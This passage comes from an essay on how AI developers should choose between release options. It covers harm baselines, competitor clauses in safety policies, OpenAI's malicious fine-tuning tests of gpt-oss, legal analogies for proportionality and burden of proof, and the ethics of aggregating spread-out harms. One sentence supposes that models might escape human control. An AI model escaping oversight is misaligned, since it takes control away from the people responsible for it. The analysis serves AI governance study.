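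The method also gives $49.9 billion of added harm for a model that never completes the simulated network takeover, so most of the estimate has little to do with the ability that made Mythos Preview unusual. Some of that harm may already be possible with models on sale, so the choice of baseline matters. It also matters whether it is morally right to add up many small losses in this way.

Other errors could make the estimate too low. The estimate includes only about $0.25 billion in added damage from the most skilled attackers under public access. GovAI's *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* concludes that programs that spread between computers by themselves and destroy data could plausibly add billions of dollars a year in damage if AI let a quarter of moderately skilled attackers find the rare flaws such programs need. Adding $5 billion for this would not change any of the three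 choices.

A larger omission is that the formula applies the AI-assisted success rate only to extra attacks, although criminals who are already active could use the model too. If their attacks also succeeded at that rate wherever it is higher than their current one, public access would add about $164 billion of harm instead of $68 billion. Filtered access would then do slightly more harm than good, and all three rules would choose trusted access.

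## Less harmful than what

Anterola and colleagues measured a model's harm against the crime people would commit without AI. Suppose models already on sale would enable half of the added harm anyway. Compared with those models, moving from trusted to filtered access adds about $19.5 billion of harm a year instead of $39 billion. With a margin of 2, the extra benefit needed to justify the move falls from $78 billion to $39 billion. The move brings $65 billion of extra benefit in the invented figures, so the developer switches to filtered access even though its model hasn't changed.

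The switch rests on a mistake, because if the models on sale already make half of the harm possible, they probably provide some of the benefits too. If they provide half of the benefits, filtered access adds only $32.5 billion, and the developer stays with trusted access. A developer that measures harm against rivals' models and benefits against a world without AI can make almost any release look acceptable.

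"Less harmful" therefore has no meaning until someone has fixed a baseline and a list of options.

### Harm and the default action

The most widely accepted definition of harm is the counterfactual comparative account. On this account, an action harms a person if she would have been better off overall without it. In *Counterfactual harm*, Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022) turned the account into a formula that an AI system could use when making decisions that affect people.

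Their example is a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the rest. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills 20%. Either way 80% of patients survive, so survival rates alone don't distinguish the treatments. But treatment 1 kills no one, while treatment 2 kills some patients who would have recovered untreated (10% of all patients).

To calculate harm, one first chooses a default action, such as giving no treatment. The harm of the action taken is then the expected value of

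max(0, U_default − U_actual)

where U measures how well off the person is. Harm is zero whenever she does at least as well as she would have done under the default. Swapping the two terms gives the benefit. If survival counts as 1 and death as 0, treatment 1 has an expected benefit of 0.3 and no harm, while treatment 2 has a benefit of 0.4 and a harm of 0.1. Both have a net benefit of 0.3.

Richens and colleagues then add a weight λ for aversion to harm. The decision-maker accepts one more unit of harm only in return for 1 + λ units of benefit, so 1 + λ is the margin k. With a margin of 2, treatment 1 scores 0.3 and treatment 2 scores 0.2. Treatment 1 scores higher at any margin above 1.

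These numbers depend on the default. Richens and colleagues suggest using a placebo as the default when judging a medicine, and standard clinical practice when judging a negligent decision. Suppose treatment 1 is standard practice, under which 80% of patients would survive. If the treatments work independently, treatment 2 kills a fifth of those patients, so its harm rises from 0.1 to 0.16. Giving no treatment was harmless by definition when it was the default, but now has a harm of 0.3.

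The same thing happens with AI models. Withholding a model cannot harm anyone if the default is to keep it internal, but it harms everyone the model would have helped if the default is that people have access. The formula works with either default, so a developer and its critics can both use it correctly and still disagree about which of them is proposing the harmful option.

### Two developers who each make no difference

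The counterfactual account can mislead when more than one party would have caused the same harm. Suppose two developers release equally capable models, and criminals need only one of them to do $10 billion of damage. If either developer had withheld its model, the criminals would have used the other, so each release has a counterfactual harm of zero. Yet there would have been no damage if both had withheld their models. Each developer could therefore follow the least-harm presumption carefully without counting the $10 billion.

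Courts have faced similar cases. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, a GovAI policy brief by Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), describes a worker who was exposed to asbestos at five mines, where exposure at any two is enough to cause cancer. Each mining company can argue that the worker would have fallen ill even without the exposure at its mine. Courts in some jurisdictions would still hold every company liable.

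One remedy is to ask what would have happened if both developers had held back, and to treat the $10 billion as harm they cause together. Richens and colleagues also think a fuller analysis of causes can resolve cases where the counterfactual account seems to fail. This helps more with assigning blame afterwards than with a decision one developer must make alone. If the rival has already published its weights, holding back will not prevent the damage.

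A developer's release still adds expected harm if its rival has not yet released anything. Suppose the developer thinks there is an 80% chance that the rival will release regardless. Its own release then adds $2 billion of expected harm, because there is a 20% chance that it causes $10 billion of harm that would not otherwise occur. The 80% estimate is also questionable, because the rival may be making the same calculation. Each developer would then be releasing because it expects the other to.

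### Before AI or after it

*Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*, a 2025 workshop paper, separates two baselines that developers use. A pre-AI baseline is a world without modern AI systems, such as one with only the technology of 2023. A post-AI baseline includes the most dangerous models already available. The paper finds that developers' safety policies are inconsistent in specifying which baseline they use.

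OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) uses two baselines. A model reaches the "High" level in biology if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known threats, compared with the tools available in 2021, which serve as a pre-AI baseline. But when the company's Safety Advisory Group, a committee of its own leaders, judges whether the safeguards are sufficient, it also considers the risk from other companies' models. OpenAI could therefore rate a model "High" against the first baseline and set its safeguards partly against the second.

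A post-AI baseline can hide a large total increase. Suppose ten models come out one after another, and each raises the risk by 5% compared with the situation just before its release. The total is then

1.05¹⁰ ≈ 1.63

times the original risk, a rise of 63%, although every developer can truthfully report 5%. If the public would tolerate a rise of at most 25%, the fifth release would exceed it. Starting from $500 billion of cybercrime a year, the ten releases would add about $314 billion, of which the last would add $39 billion.

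The least-harm presumption gives some protection here. If the extra benefit of each release is more than k times its extra harm, the total extra benefit of all ten is also more than k times their total extra harm. But the protection fails if developers treat a 5% rise as too small to need justifying. It also fails if damage grows faster than the measured risk, as it might if hospitals could cope with a few attacks a month but not a few dozen. A fixed ceiling on added harm, like the $1 billion used earlier for precaution, gives even less protection on a post-AI baseline because the count restarts from zero with every release.

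A pre-AI baseline has the opposite fault. It would attribute the whole 63% increase in risk to the tenth developer, although risk would still be 55% above that baseline if the developer held back. It is therefore a poor guide to what one company can change, even if it is the better guide to whether the total risk has become too high.

The workshop paper recommends that developers state which baseline they use, disclose more about the factors behind the risk, and prepare to reduce the total risk by the time it becomes unacceptable. The last is the hardest for a single developer because it controls only its own share of the risk.

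### When a rival has released first

Some companies have written the post-AI baseline into their rules. Williams and colleagues examined the safety policies of 13 companies in October 2025 and found that at least six referred, explicitly or implicitly, to competitors' models.

| Company | What it compared its model with | What could follow |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | A rival that has passed, or is about to pass, a capability threshold without equivalent safeguards | It might lower its own safeguards, while admitting the overall risk and pressing the US government to act |
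| OpenAI | A rival's High or Critical system without comparable safeguards | It could adjust its own safeguards on three conditions |
| Google DeepMind | Publicly available models with similar abilities and weaker security | It might adjust its recommended level of security |
| Meta | A world without this particular model | The model is "critical" only if the catastrophe would not happen without it |
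| Microsoft | Existing tools, including open-weight models | It considers the extra ability the model provides |
| Amazon | Public research and existing tools, possibly including other models | Its thresholds concern material help beyond those |

Only Anthropic and OpenAI gave explicit reasons for lowering safeguards in response to a rival. Both argued that the total risk would hardly change.

OpenAI's clause, added in April 2025, applies when another developer builds or releases a system with High or Critical capability and lacks comparable safeguards. If OpenAI can "rigorously confirm" this, it may adjust the safeguards it requires in that area of capability, but only if:

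- it assesses that the change "does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm"
- it publicly acknowledges the change
- it keeps its safeguards "at a level more protective than the other AI developer", and shares information to validate this claim

Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI would consider releasing even a "critical risk" model if a rival had released a similar one. The clause does cover Critical systems, but its conditions are tighter than that summary suggests. Its weakest point is the word "meaningfully", which is not quantified. The clause also covers only severe harm, which OpenAI defines as death or grave injury to thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. An extra $10 billion of fraud would not count, although it would under the least-harm presumption.

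The clause still appears to be current. In May 2026 OpenAI published a second policy, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union. It keeps the 2021 baseline for biology and has no clause about competitors. But OpenAI (2026) said that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks. By early December, OpenAI had apparently not published the rewrite that Constantin reported in August.

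Anthropic has widened the exceptions to its restrictions since 2023. That year it reserved the right to loosen them only in an "extreme emergency" and in consultation with governments. By October 2024 it could do so if a rival lacked equivalent safeguards. In February 2026, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic revises AI safety pledge as competition heats up*, the company said it would not stop developing a model it classed as dangerous if a competitor had already released a comparable or better one. Anthropic argued, as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*, that if careful developers paused alone, those with the weakest protections would set the pace.

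*Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, by the person who led the policy's rewrite, points out that earlier versions had always warned that Anthropic might drop key commitments if others did not make similar ones. Zvi replies in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that people had relied on those commitments, and that breaking them makes later cooperation between companies harder. That harm belongs in the calculation too, because lowering safeguards changes what a developer's rivals expect of it.

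A company does not have to use such a clause. Eadicicco (2026) reported on November 30, in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, that Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures could keep up.

### Does the total risk really stay the same?

To justify lowering its safeguards, a company has to know that a rival's model is as dangerous as its own, that the rival's safeguards are weaker, and that the change will not raise the total risk. Williams and colleagues doubt that companies can establish any of this reliably. Anthropic could not say for certain whether Claude Opus 4 had crossed a threshold, and it would know much less about a rival's model. Similarly, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), OpenAI cited its training pause as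 an example of a safety decision it had to make without knowing whether other laboratories applied comparable standards.

Even with good information, total harm may rise. Criminals may not know about the rival's model, or may find it hard to set up, and keep using the better-known one. They may also get further with two models than with one, if each is good at something the other does badly. Some harms also depend on how many people use a model. If a chatbot gives dangerous medical advice, a second chatbot with the same fault exposes its own users to it. And if two models each have an independent 1% chance of escaping human control, the chance that at least one escapes is almost 2%.

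A principle in European transport regulation requires a new system to be no more dangerous than the existing state of the art. That baseline tends to improve safety, whereas under a competitor clause the least careful company can lower the standard. Williams and colleagues remark that an aviation company could hardly persuade a regulator to accept lower safety by pointing out that a competitor had caused more deaths.

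They do not propose banning the practice, but they recommend that nobody treat it as best practice without much more analysis and public discussion. They leave detailed remedies to later work. Their conclusion is cautious given their objections, but the companies' argument is sound in at least one situation. If an equally capable model is well known, free to download and easy to run, refusing the same requests on a hosted model may protect hardly anyone.

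### The case of gpt-oss

OpenAI had to choose baselines when it considered publishing the weights of gpt-oss in 2025. Anyone could alter the model after publication, so testing it unmodified would have revealed little. OpenAI therefore tried to make it as dangerous as possible, a method it called malicious fine-tuning. For biology, it trained the model on tasks related to creating threats and let it browse the web. For cybersecurity, it trained the model to write and run code in capture-the-flag contests, where players break into systems to find hidden text.

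The altered models did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that was below the High level in both areas. They might have been slightly more capable in biology than other open models, but they were not substantially better than the best of them. These results contributed to the decision to publish.

The comparison with o3 is somewhat reassuring against a pre-AI baseline, since the High level for biology is defined relative to the tools of 2021. But o3 ran on OpenAI's computers, where the company could block requests and ban users, so a weaker model without those protections could still do more harm. The comparison with other open models avoids this problem, because their safeguards are just as easy to remove, but it uses a post-AI baseline. The same test scores would have looked more worrying if nobody else had published a capable model. Once gpt-oss was public, it became part of the baseline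 for whoever published next.

Both comparisons are between models, but the presumption compares ways of releasing the same model. To apply it, OpenAI would also have had to ask how much of the benefit of gpt-oss people could get through hosted access, and how much harm that would avoid. Open weights could well have met that standard, since private use and free adaptation are among the main reasons for publishing weights, and the tests suggested that the added danger was small.

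### Who should write the list of options

A developer can make its plan look least harmful by leaving a safer one out of the comparison, such as trusted access in the cybercrime example. It could also list trusted access only in a version limited to 20 universities, which offers so little benefit that almost any other option is better, and omit a version open to 5,000 hospitals and security firms.

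An option can also be missing because nobody prepared it. Identity checks take time to build, so a developer that starts on them a week before launch can truthfully say that trusted access is unavailable. If "available" means available on launch day, neglect makes the more harmful options easier to justify. The list should therefore include any option the developer could reasonably have prepared if it had started when it first expected the model to be dangerous.

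OpenAI's procedure begins with a proposed deployment, and the Safety Advisory Group assesses whether its safeguards are sufficient. If they are, the group can recommend going ahead. The procedure provides for the group to recommend "alternative deployment conditions" or stronger safeguards only if the existing ones are insufficient, and the group aims to keep these recommendations as targeted and non-disruptive as possible. OpenAI's leadership then makes the final decision. The procedure therefore does not guarantee that a safer alternative will be considered when the original plan has sufficient safeguards.

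Developers have to help write the list because they know what their systems can do and what each option would cost. They also have the strongest reason to leave options out. One solution would be a standard minimum list of the five release options and a short delay, which outside evaluators could add to. The developer could reject any entry as impractical but would have to explain why. Environmental regulators have experience with assessments of this kind. The list would still need a limit, because a critic who can keep adding options can delay a release indefinitely.

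### What could settle the baseline

Tests can show what rival models do, and investigators can find out which ones criminals use. This evidence answers only part of the question, because it cannot show whether a developer is entitled to treat other companies' carelessness as a given.

A reasonable compromise is to include in the baseline only what nobody can undo. Published weights would count because they will remain available whatever the developer decides. A rival could add safeguards to its hosted model or withdraw it, so that model would be left out, and there is even less reason to count a release that a rival is only expected to make. European rules may already make part of this distinction. Williams and colleagues read the EU's code of practice as letting a company compare itself with open models when deciding how well to protect its weights from theft, but they find it less clear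 that the company may do so when deciding on safeguards against misuse.

Even this compromise would let one reckless company raise the baseline for everyone by publishing a dangerous model, so developers also need to report overall risk, measured from a fixed date. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Anthropic's risk reports now have to assess both overall and marginal risk. The marginal figure is better for choosing between release options, and the overall figure for deciding when the industry or a government has to step in.

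Shared rules would remove much of the disagreement, because a developer could then assume that its rivals had comparable safeguards. OpenAI proposed something like this in late November 2026. InfoCom reported that it wants companies to show that they have adequate safeguards whenever a model is about to pass an agreed capability limit, so that more careful companies are not at a disadvantage. OpenAI did not specify how the limits would be enforced. It suggested basing them partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. The figures it published for its own models came from internal code that outsiders cannot check.

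## How clearly benefits must outweigh harms, and who must show it

A developer and its critics can agree on the baseline and the options but still disagree about how much an option's benefits must outweigh its harms, and about who must show that they do. Courts and regulators in other fields have dealt with both problems for decades, so their experience is some evidence of whether the presumption could work in practice.

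### Gross disproportion

In *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949), the English Court of Appeal considered whether a mine's owner should have secured the roof and sides of an underground road. Lord Justice Asquith said that deciding whether a precaution is "reasonably practicable" means weighing the risk against the money, time and trouble needed to remove it. To leave the risk in place, the owner must show a "gross disproportion" between the two, with the risk insignificant compared with the sacrifice.

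The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, still follows this test, though it accepts that the courts have the final word. HSE's *ALARP "at a glance"* (ALARP stands for "as low as reasonably practicable") describes the test as a presumption that the employer should adopt the safety measure. Under Section 40 of the *Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974*, an employer prosecuted for breaching a duty to do what is reasonably practicable must prove that doing more was not reasonably practicable. SHP's *Legislation and proportionality reckoning with risk* notes that Edwards was a personal-injury claim from before that Act, not a criminal case.

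The test has the same form as the least-harm presumption. Suppose a factory could fit a guard that costs C and would prevent harm worth H. Going without the guard is the more harmful option, and its benefit is the money saved. The employer may choose it only if

C > k × H

HSE calls k the disproportion factor. The courts have never said how large it should be, and HSE has no formula for it. As a rule of thumb, HSE's guidance uses the figures it submitted to a 1987 inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear power station: up to 3 for risks to workers, 2 for low risks to the public and 10 for high risks to the public.

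HSE's *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) checklist* applies the test to a chemical plant with a 1 in 100,000 chance each year of an explosion that would kill 20 people and injure 340. Over the 25 years the plant will run, the expected harm is £9,283, with a death valued at about £1.3 million in 2003 prices. HSE thinks a factor above 10 is unlikely, so the company might have to spend up to about £93,000, ten times the expected harm, to remove the risk.

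Uncertainty in the evidence counts against the employer. HSE warns that the inputs to such a calculation may be uncertain by a factor of three or more. If the explosion were three times as likely, the company might have to spend up to £279,000. The company would therefore lack a compelling case for refusing to spend £200,000 unless it had already used the most pessimistic figures. A developer that treated the cybercrime estimates this way would use the top of GovAI's range, where trusted access comes out ahead even in a plain cost-benefit analysis.

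In British practice, HSE counts only costs that the employer bears, whereas the presumption also counts losses to users. When a developer chooses trusted access over filtered access, it loses some revenue, but most of the loss falls on people who can no longer use the model. If a regulator copied HSE's rule exactly, those people's losses would not count, and a developer could hardly ever justify a wider release. A factor of 10 in British safety law is therefore poor evidence for a margin of 10 in AI release.

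HSE normally compares each safety measure with the present situation, and expects the employer to choose the one that leaves the least risk unless its cost is grossly disproportionate. Suppose one guard costs £10,000 and prevents £9,000 of harm, while a better one costs £80,000 and prevents £9,200. With a factor of 10, the limit for the better guard is £92,000, so it passes when the employer compares it with having no guard. Yet it costs £70,000 more than the first guard and prevents only another £200 of harm. Taken literally, HSE's method can therefore require too much safety, whereas a careless use of the presumption allows too little, as it did with drug D. Comparing each option with the best one so far avoids both mistakes.

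### Research, products and chemicals

American research rules separate the search for a safer method from the weighing of benefits. The Code of Federal Regulations' *45 CFR § 46.111* (2020) requires a committee called an institutional review board to find that researchers have minimised the risks to volunteers. Researchers must not expose volunteers to unnecessary risk and should, where appropriate, use procedures the volunteers are already having as patients. For example, if patients already give blood every week, a researcher may be able to use those samples instead of taking more.

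The board then decides whether the remaining risks are reasonable in relation to the expected benefits to the volunteers and the importance of the knowledge. A very valuable study can still fail if an equally sound design would be safer. The regulation sets no numerical margin. In effect, the researcher has the burden of proof, because the board may approve a study only after finding that it meets every requirement, and other officials at the institution cannot overrule a refusal.

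The board must leave out the possible long-range effects of applying the knowledge gained from the research. This keeps its job manageable, but similar effects are among the main dangers of releasing an AI model. A board reviewing a study of how a virus spreads would weigh the danger to the volunteers but normally ignore the chance that someone later uses the results to make a weapon. The volunteers have also agreed to take part, unlike most people whom criminals might harm with a model.

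In American product liability law, the burden is usually on the injured person. Twerski and Henderson (2009), in *Manufacturers' Liability for Defective Product Designs*, found that in the great majority of states a claim about a dangerous design reaches a jury only if the claimant has plausible evidence of a reasonable alternative design that could have prevented or reduced the injury. Both helped to write the Restatement, an influential summary of the law that adopts this test, so they are not neutral. They compare the test to the negligence rule associated with Judge Learned Hand, which amounts to a margin of 1 because people should take a precaution if it costs less than the expected harm it would prevent.

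Claimants have less to prove in California. In *Barker v. Lull* (1978), the California Supreme Court held that a design can also be defective if its benefits do not outweigh its inherent danger. Once a claimant has shown that the design caused the injury, the manufacturer must show that the benefits outweigh the danger. In *Pietrone v. American Honda Motor Co* (1987), Honda had to justify leaving a motorcycle's spinning rear wheel exposed close to the passenger's foot pegs.

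American courts ask whether a manufacturer could have made a safer version of the same kind of product. According to Twerski and Henderson, these courts have never held a manufacturer liable because a whole category of product does more harm than good. If someone sued over an open-weights model, the developer could argue that a hosted model is a different kind of product because nobody can download it. If the court agreed, it would not compare the two forms of release, as the presumption requires.

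Regulators and companies use alternatives assessment to find safer replacements for hazardous chemicals. They identify what the chemical does and list other ways of doing it, which may include redesigning the product so it no longer needs the chemical. They then compare the options on hazard, exposure, effects over the whole life cycle, technical feasibility and cost. There is no single protocol, and no standard for how much better an alternative must be. California requires firms to carry out these assessments for selected chemicals in consumer products, so there the firm has to produce the evidence.

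Starting with the job to be done would help AI developers too. A developer that wants to publish a model's weights so that researchers can audit it should ask whether the researchers could do the audit under trusted access instead. Comparing several kinds of harm also helps prevent what chemists call a regrettable substitution, such as replacing a chemical that causes cancer with one that damages nerves. A developer would make a similar mistake if it restricted its model so tightly that most users moved to a less safe one.

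| Field | Test | Margin | Who must prove it |
|---|---|---|---|
| British workplace safety | Adopt a safety measure unless its cost is grossly disproportionate | Roughly 2 to 10 | The employer |
| American research on people | Minimise the risks, then judge whether the rest are reasonable given the benefits | No number | The researcher, in effect |
| American product liability | Look for a reasonable alternative design | About 1 | Usually the injured person, but often the manufacturer in California |
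| Hazardous chemicals | Compare other ways of doing the same job | No number | The firm, where the law requires an assessment |

Whether to use a factor of 1 or one of HSE's factors can matter more than which of HSE's factors to use, as in the cybercrime example with the original benefits.

### What AI release has and what it lacks

AI developers' five release options are easier to compare than two unrelated chemicals because they are all ways of distributing the same model. Some developers may still claim that only one option serves their purpose. HSE accepts that it cannot reject a design that a business needs to achieve its essential purpose, though it expects such cases to be rare. A company founded to publish open models might argue that it needs open weights in the same way. That argument would be weak if the company's real purpose was to provide useful software, since hosted models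 can also do that.

Fraud and ransomware existed before today's AI models, and there is some record of what they cost. There is no comparable record of attacks with viruses that amateurs made using AI. Analysts don't always need a long record to estimate a risk. They can estimate how often a chemical plant will explode without observing one for 100,000 years. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) explains that analysts in nuclear power and aviation break a possible accident into steps and work out how the steps could combine. It recommends that AI developers do the same. This will be harder for AI because attackers change tactics when something fails, whereas engineers can test a valve thousands of times under the same conditions.

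HSE's inspectors also rarely need a calculation, because they mostly compare an employer's precautions with established good practice. An employer cannot use a cost-benefit analysis to avoid good practice unless its alternative is clearly at least as effective. AI developers have some common precautions, such as identity checks and filters, but much less experience of how well they work. HSE warns employers that a practice is not necessarily good just because everyone in an industry follows it.

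AI release decisions most obviously lack an outside judge. In other fields, inspectors can stop work at an unsafe plant, review boards can refuse a study, and courts can order a manufacturer to pay. In aviation, the US Federal Aviation Administration requires catastrophic failures to happen less than once in a billion flight hours, which is about 114,000 years of continuous flying by one aircraft. This rule limits risk without setting how far benefits must outweigh harms, but manufacturers didn't choose the limit themselves.

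Campos and colleagues found in early 2025 that no AI developer had explicitly set a comparable limit. Developers set one implicitly when they chose safeguards, and outsiders could seldom tell what it was. Campos and colleagues think that regulators should set the limit through a democratic process, and that developers should publish their own until then. One example is a 10% limit on the yearly chance that a model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure.

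### What AI law requires

The first draft of the European Union's AI Act would have made companies reduce the risks of high-risk systems, such as those that affect who gets a job or a place in education, "as far as possible". Fraser and Bello y Villarino (2023), in *Acceptable risks in Europe's proposed AI Act*, objected that this left no room for considering cost. The European Commission had interpreted a similar requirement for medical devices just as strictly. The bodies that certify devices complained that they did not know where risk reduction should stop, and some consultants advised manufacturers to keep their cost calculations in a separate document.

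The Act as passed is a compromise. Under Article 9, companies must eliminate or reduce risks through design "as far as technically feasible", and must judge the remaining risk to be acceptable. The article covers only risks that a company can reasonably reduce through design or development, or by providing technical information. Companies have to look for safer designs, but they do not have to compare ways of releasing a system. The Act also sets no margin by which benefits must outweigh harms.

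A different part of the Act covers general-purpose models. It requires developers of the most capable ones to assess and mitigate systemic risks, meaning risks that could affect the public on a large scale. Developers can sign the code of practice to help show that they comply. Those that sign must define tiers of risk, explain how they decide whether a risk is acceptable, and go ahead with a model only if the risks are acceptable. These requirements go beyond disclosure, but developers largely decide what "acceptable" means, and the code does not require them to pick the least harmful release option or to show that benefits exceed harms by any ratio.

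California's SB 53 relies mainly on disclosure. Large developers must publish and follow a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks, and must publish a report when they release a new model. They choose their own thresholds, and the law does not set a margin by which benefits must outweigh harms or require developers to compare release options. It partly settles the argument about baselines by not counting a risk as catastrophic if it comes from information that people could already find in much the same form from a source other than an AI model.

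New York nearly went further. The version of the RAISE Act that its legislature passed in June 2025 would have banned developers from deploying a model if doing so would create an "unreasonable risk of critical harm". Courts might have interpreted "unreasonable" as they do in negligence cases. Fraser and Bello y Villarino explain that courts in those cases consider how likely and severe the harm is, what precautions would cost, and how much they would reduce the activity's usefulness. A judge could then have asked whether the developer should have chosen a safer form of release.

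Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Act after she and legislators agreed to remove the ban and bring the rest close to California's law. The final Act relies mainly on disclosure and on developers following their own frameworks. It does not set a margin by which benefits must outweigh harms or require developers to compare release options.

### How OpenAI decides that a risk is acceptable

The *Frontier Governance Framework*, which OpenAI wrote with these Californian and European rules in mind, is an example of what they lead to in practice. OpenAI uses tests and expert judgement to place a model in tiers according to its capabilities, for example in cyberattacks or weapons development. It then considers how likely and how large the remaining harm would be with its safeguards in place. OpenAI may deploy the model if this risk is within "acceptable levels", with an appropriate safety margin.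 Otherwise, it does not deploy it without further safeguards. OpenAI also records why it considers the risk acceptable and what might later undermine that conclusion.

The framework gives no number for the acceptable level of risk or for the safety margin. OpenAI's example of a safety margin is the kind of precautionary classification it used for ChatGPT agent. OpenAI has no settled tiers for harmful manipulation, such as using a model to interfere in an election, and calls its approach to this risk "exploratory". Outsiders can therefore check whether OpenAI followed its procedure, but would struggle to show that a particular risk was too high.

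The framework gives benefits no stated role in the decision. In this respect it is closer to the precautionary ceiling in the cybercrime example than to the least-harm presumption. Like other threshold-based policies, it also lets OpenAI choose a riskier form of release for a trivial extra benefit, as long as the risk stays within the acceptable level.

### Who should have to prove it

British law places the burden of proof on employers partly because they should already know what they could have done. In 1975 a member of Parliament asked the government to place it on the prosecution instead. The minister Harold Walker refused, saying that defendants "will already have considered" which precautions were practicable, because the law required them to (Hansard, 1975).

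The argument is at least as strong for AI developers. They have the test results, the records of blocked requests and the best information about what each release option would cost. Outsiders who had to prove a model was dangerous would often need access that only the developer could give them. By the time they had other evidence, such as a series of attacks, the weights might already be public.

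Critics reply that nobody can prove a general-purpose tool safe. People use language models for a wide range of tasks, and testers can try only a few. A model that fails a test of a dangerous skill may still have that skill, because the testers may not have found the right way to bring it out. OpenAI therefore treats such results as a lower bound on what a model can do. Fraser and Bello y Villarino add that a developer can always take one more precaution. If the law demanded proof of safety, honest developers might be unable to release anything useful, while others might hide their reasoning, as some makers of medical devices were told to do.

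This is a good objection to demanding proof of safety, but British employers don't have to prove safety. They have to prove that doing more was not reasonably practicable, and HSE expects them to consider only hazards that are reasonably foreseeable. Under the presumption, a developer that wants filtered access likewise needs only a good estimate of how that option's benefits and harms differ from those of trusted access, not a complete account of what people might do with the model. This comparison reduces the problem of unknown dangers but doesn't remove it, because they still matter if filtered access would make them worse.

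The burden can also be lighter for safer models, since HSE asks for more rigorous evidence as the risk rises. A developer might need only a page to justify publishing a small speech transcription model. But HSE makes no allowance for an employer's ability to pay, and a regulator that did the same would expect as much from a small laboratory as from OpenAI if their models were equally dangerous. That seems right, because an attack harms its victims just as much when the developer has little money.

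One compromise would divide the burden of proof, much as California does in product liability cases. An outside evaluator would first have to describe a realistic way the release could cause serious harm, or name a safer option that the developer had not considered. The developer would then have to show that its plan still met the test. Critics could not hold up a release with speculation alone, and the developer would have to answer the technical questions it is best placed to answer. Someone independent would also need the power to decide whether the answers were good enough. Neither the European rules for general-purpose models nor the laws in California and New York require a developer to get approval before a release.

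## Harms spread over many people

Defenders of the least-harm presumption usually explain it with cases where the victim is easy to identify, such as the person on the side track in the trolley case. The people an AI model hurts are often harder to identify. In the cybercrime estimate, for example, most of the added harm came from small crimes against very large numbers of people.

Suppose a developer can release a model to 100 million people. The model would save each of them time worth $30 a year, but would also give each a one-in-a-million chance of dying in an attack it made possible. About 100 of them would probably die, although nobody can say which ones. If preventing a death is worth $10 million, each person's added risk costs $10.

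### Adding up gains and losses

An analyst who cares only about total welfare would release the model, because the gain of $3 billion exceeds the loss of $1 billion. The presumption also favours release with a margin of 2, but not with a margin of 4. Many philosophers object to aggregation, which means adding up small gains to different people to outweigh someone's death. If the model were worth only $11 to each user, total welfare would still be higher with release, but 100 people would die so that the others could save perhaps half an hour a year.

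The philosopher T. M. Scanlon imagines that heavy equipment has fallen on Jones, a worker at a television station, and is giving him painful electric shocks. Rescuing him now would interrupt a World Cup match for a huge audience. Most people think he should not have to wait, however many viewers there are. Scanlon's theory, contractualism, explains this by comparing complaints one at a time. Jones has a stronger complaint against waiting than any single viewer has against missing part of the match.

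Contractualists disagree about how to compare complaints when nobody knows who will be hurt. Ex ante contractualists, such as Frick (2015) in *Contractualism and social risk*, look at each person's prospects before the decision. Every user can expect to gain $30 and lose $10, so on this view nobody has a complaint against the release. Ex post contractualists look at how people end up. About 100 people die and nobody else has more than $30 at stake, so on this view the developer must withhold the model.

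The philosopher Alex Voorhoeve defends a middle position called limited aggregation, in which small claims can add up only if each is strong enough compared with the strongest claim on the other side. His test is whether a person could reasonably put her own claim ahead of a stranger's. She may save her own leg instead of a stranger's life, but she may not let the stranger die to spare herself a headache. Enough lost legs can therefore outweigh a death, but no number of headaches can, and a $30 saving is much closer to a headache than to a lost leg.

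The verdicts change if the risk falls on different people. In a second version, the users are safe, and the whole risk falls on one million hospital patients who don't use the model. Each patient has a 1 in 10,000 chance of dying, which costs $1,000. In a third version, the patients still bear the risk, but the model also saves 1,000 users from permanent paralysis.

| View | Users share the risk | Patients bear the risk | Patients bear the risk, 1,000 users avoid paralysis |
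|---|---|---|---|
| Total welfare | Release | Release | Release |
| Presumption, k = 2 | Release | Release | Release |
| Ex ante contractualism | Release | Withhold | Withhold |
| Ex post contractualism | Withhold | Withhold | Withhold |
| Limited aggregation, judged ex post | Withhold | Withhold | Probably release |

The presumption compares total harm, and 100 people die in every version, so its result is the same each time. A developer could add a second check that requires the release to also pass the test for each group the developer can identify. The patients get no benefit, so the release would fail. The check needs a limit, since almost any release makes some small group slightly worse off. The developer might apply it only to groups whose added risk is above a stated level.

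Limited aggregation would instead require the developer to leave mere convenience out of the benefits before applying the margin whenever deaths are among the harms. But Voorhoeve's test doesn't specify whether to judge claims before or after it is known who will be harmed. Judged before, a one-in-a-million risk of death is also a small claim, so many such risks can be added up and weighed against $30 savings.

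### Before or after

The ex ante view can reward ignorance. Suppose the attacks can kill only 100 people, all of whom have the same faulty pacemaker. Until someone discovers the fault, every user seems to face a one-in-a-million risk and the release looks acceptable. Once the fault is known, each of the 100 faces almost certain death and the same release looks wrong, although the number of deaths hasn't changed. A developer that wants to release its model therefore has a reason not to look for the fault.

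Suikkanen, in *Ex Ante and Ex Post Contractualism*, similarly objects that ex ante views give moral importance to irrelevant information about who people are. *Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk* proposes using objective risk instead of the risk people estimate from what they know. On this view, if the fault already made the 100 deaths almost certain, those 100 people would have a strong complaint even before anyone found the fault.

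*Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* raises another difficulty, arguing that ex ante contractualism cannot explain why society owes anything to victims of the risky practices it permits. If nobody had a complaint beforehand, it is hard to see why a victim's family should have one later. Yet most people would think the family deserved help. A charge of $10 a year to each user would raise $1 billion for compensation and still leave users better off.

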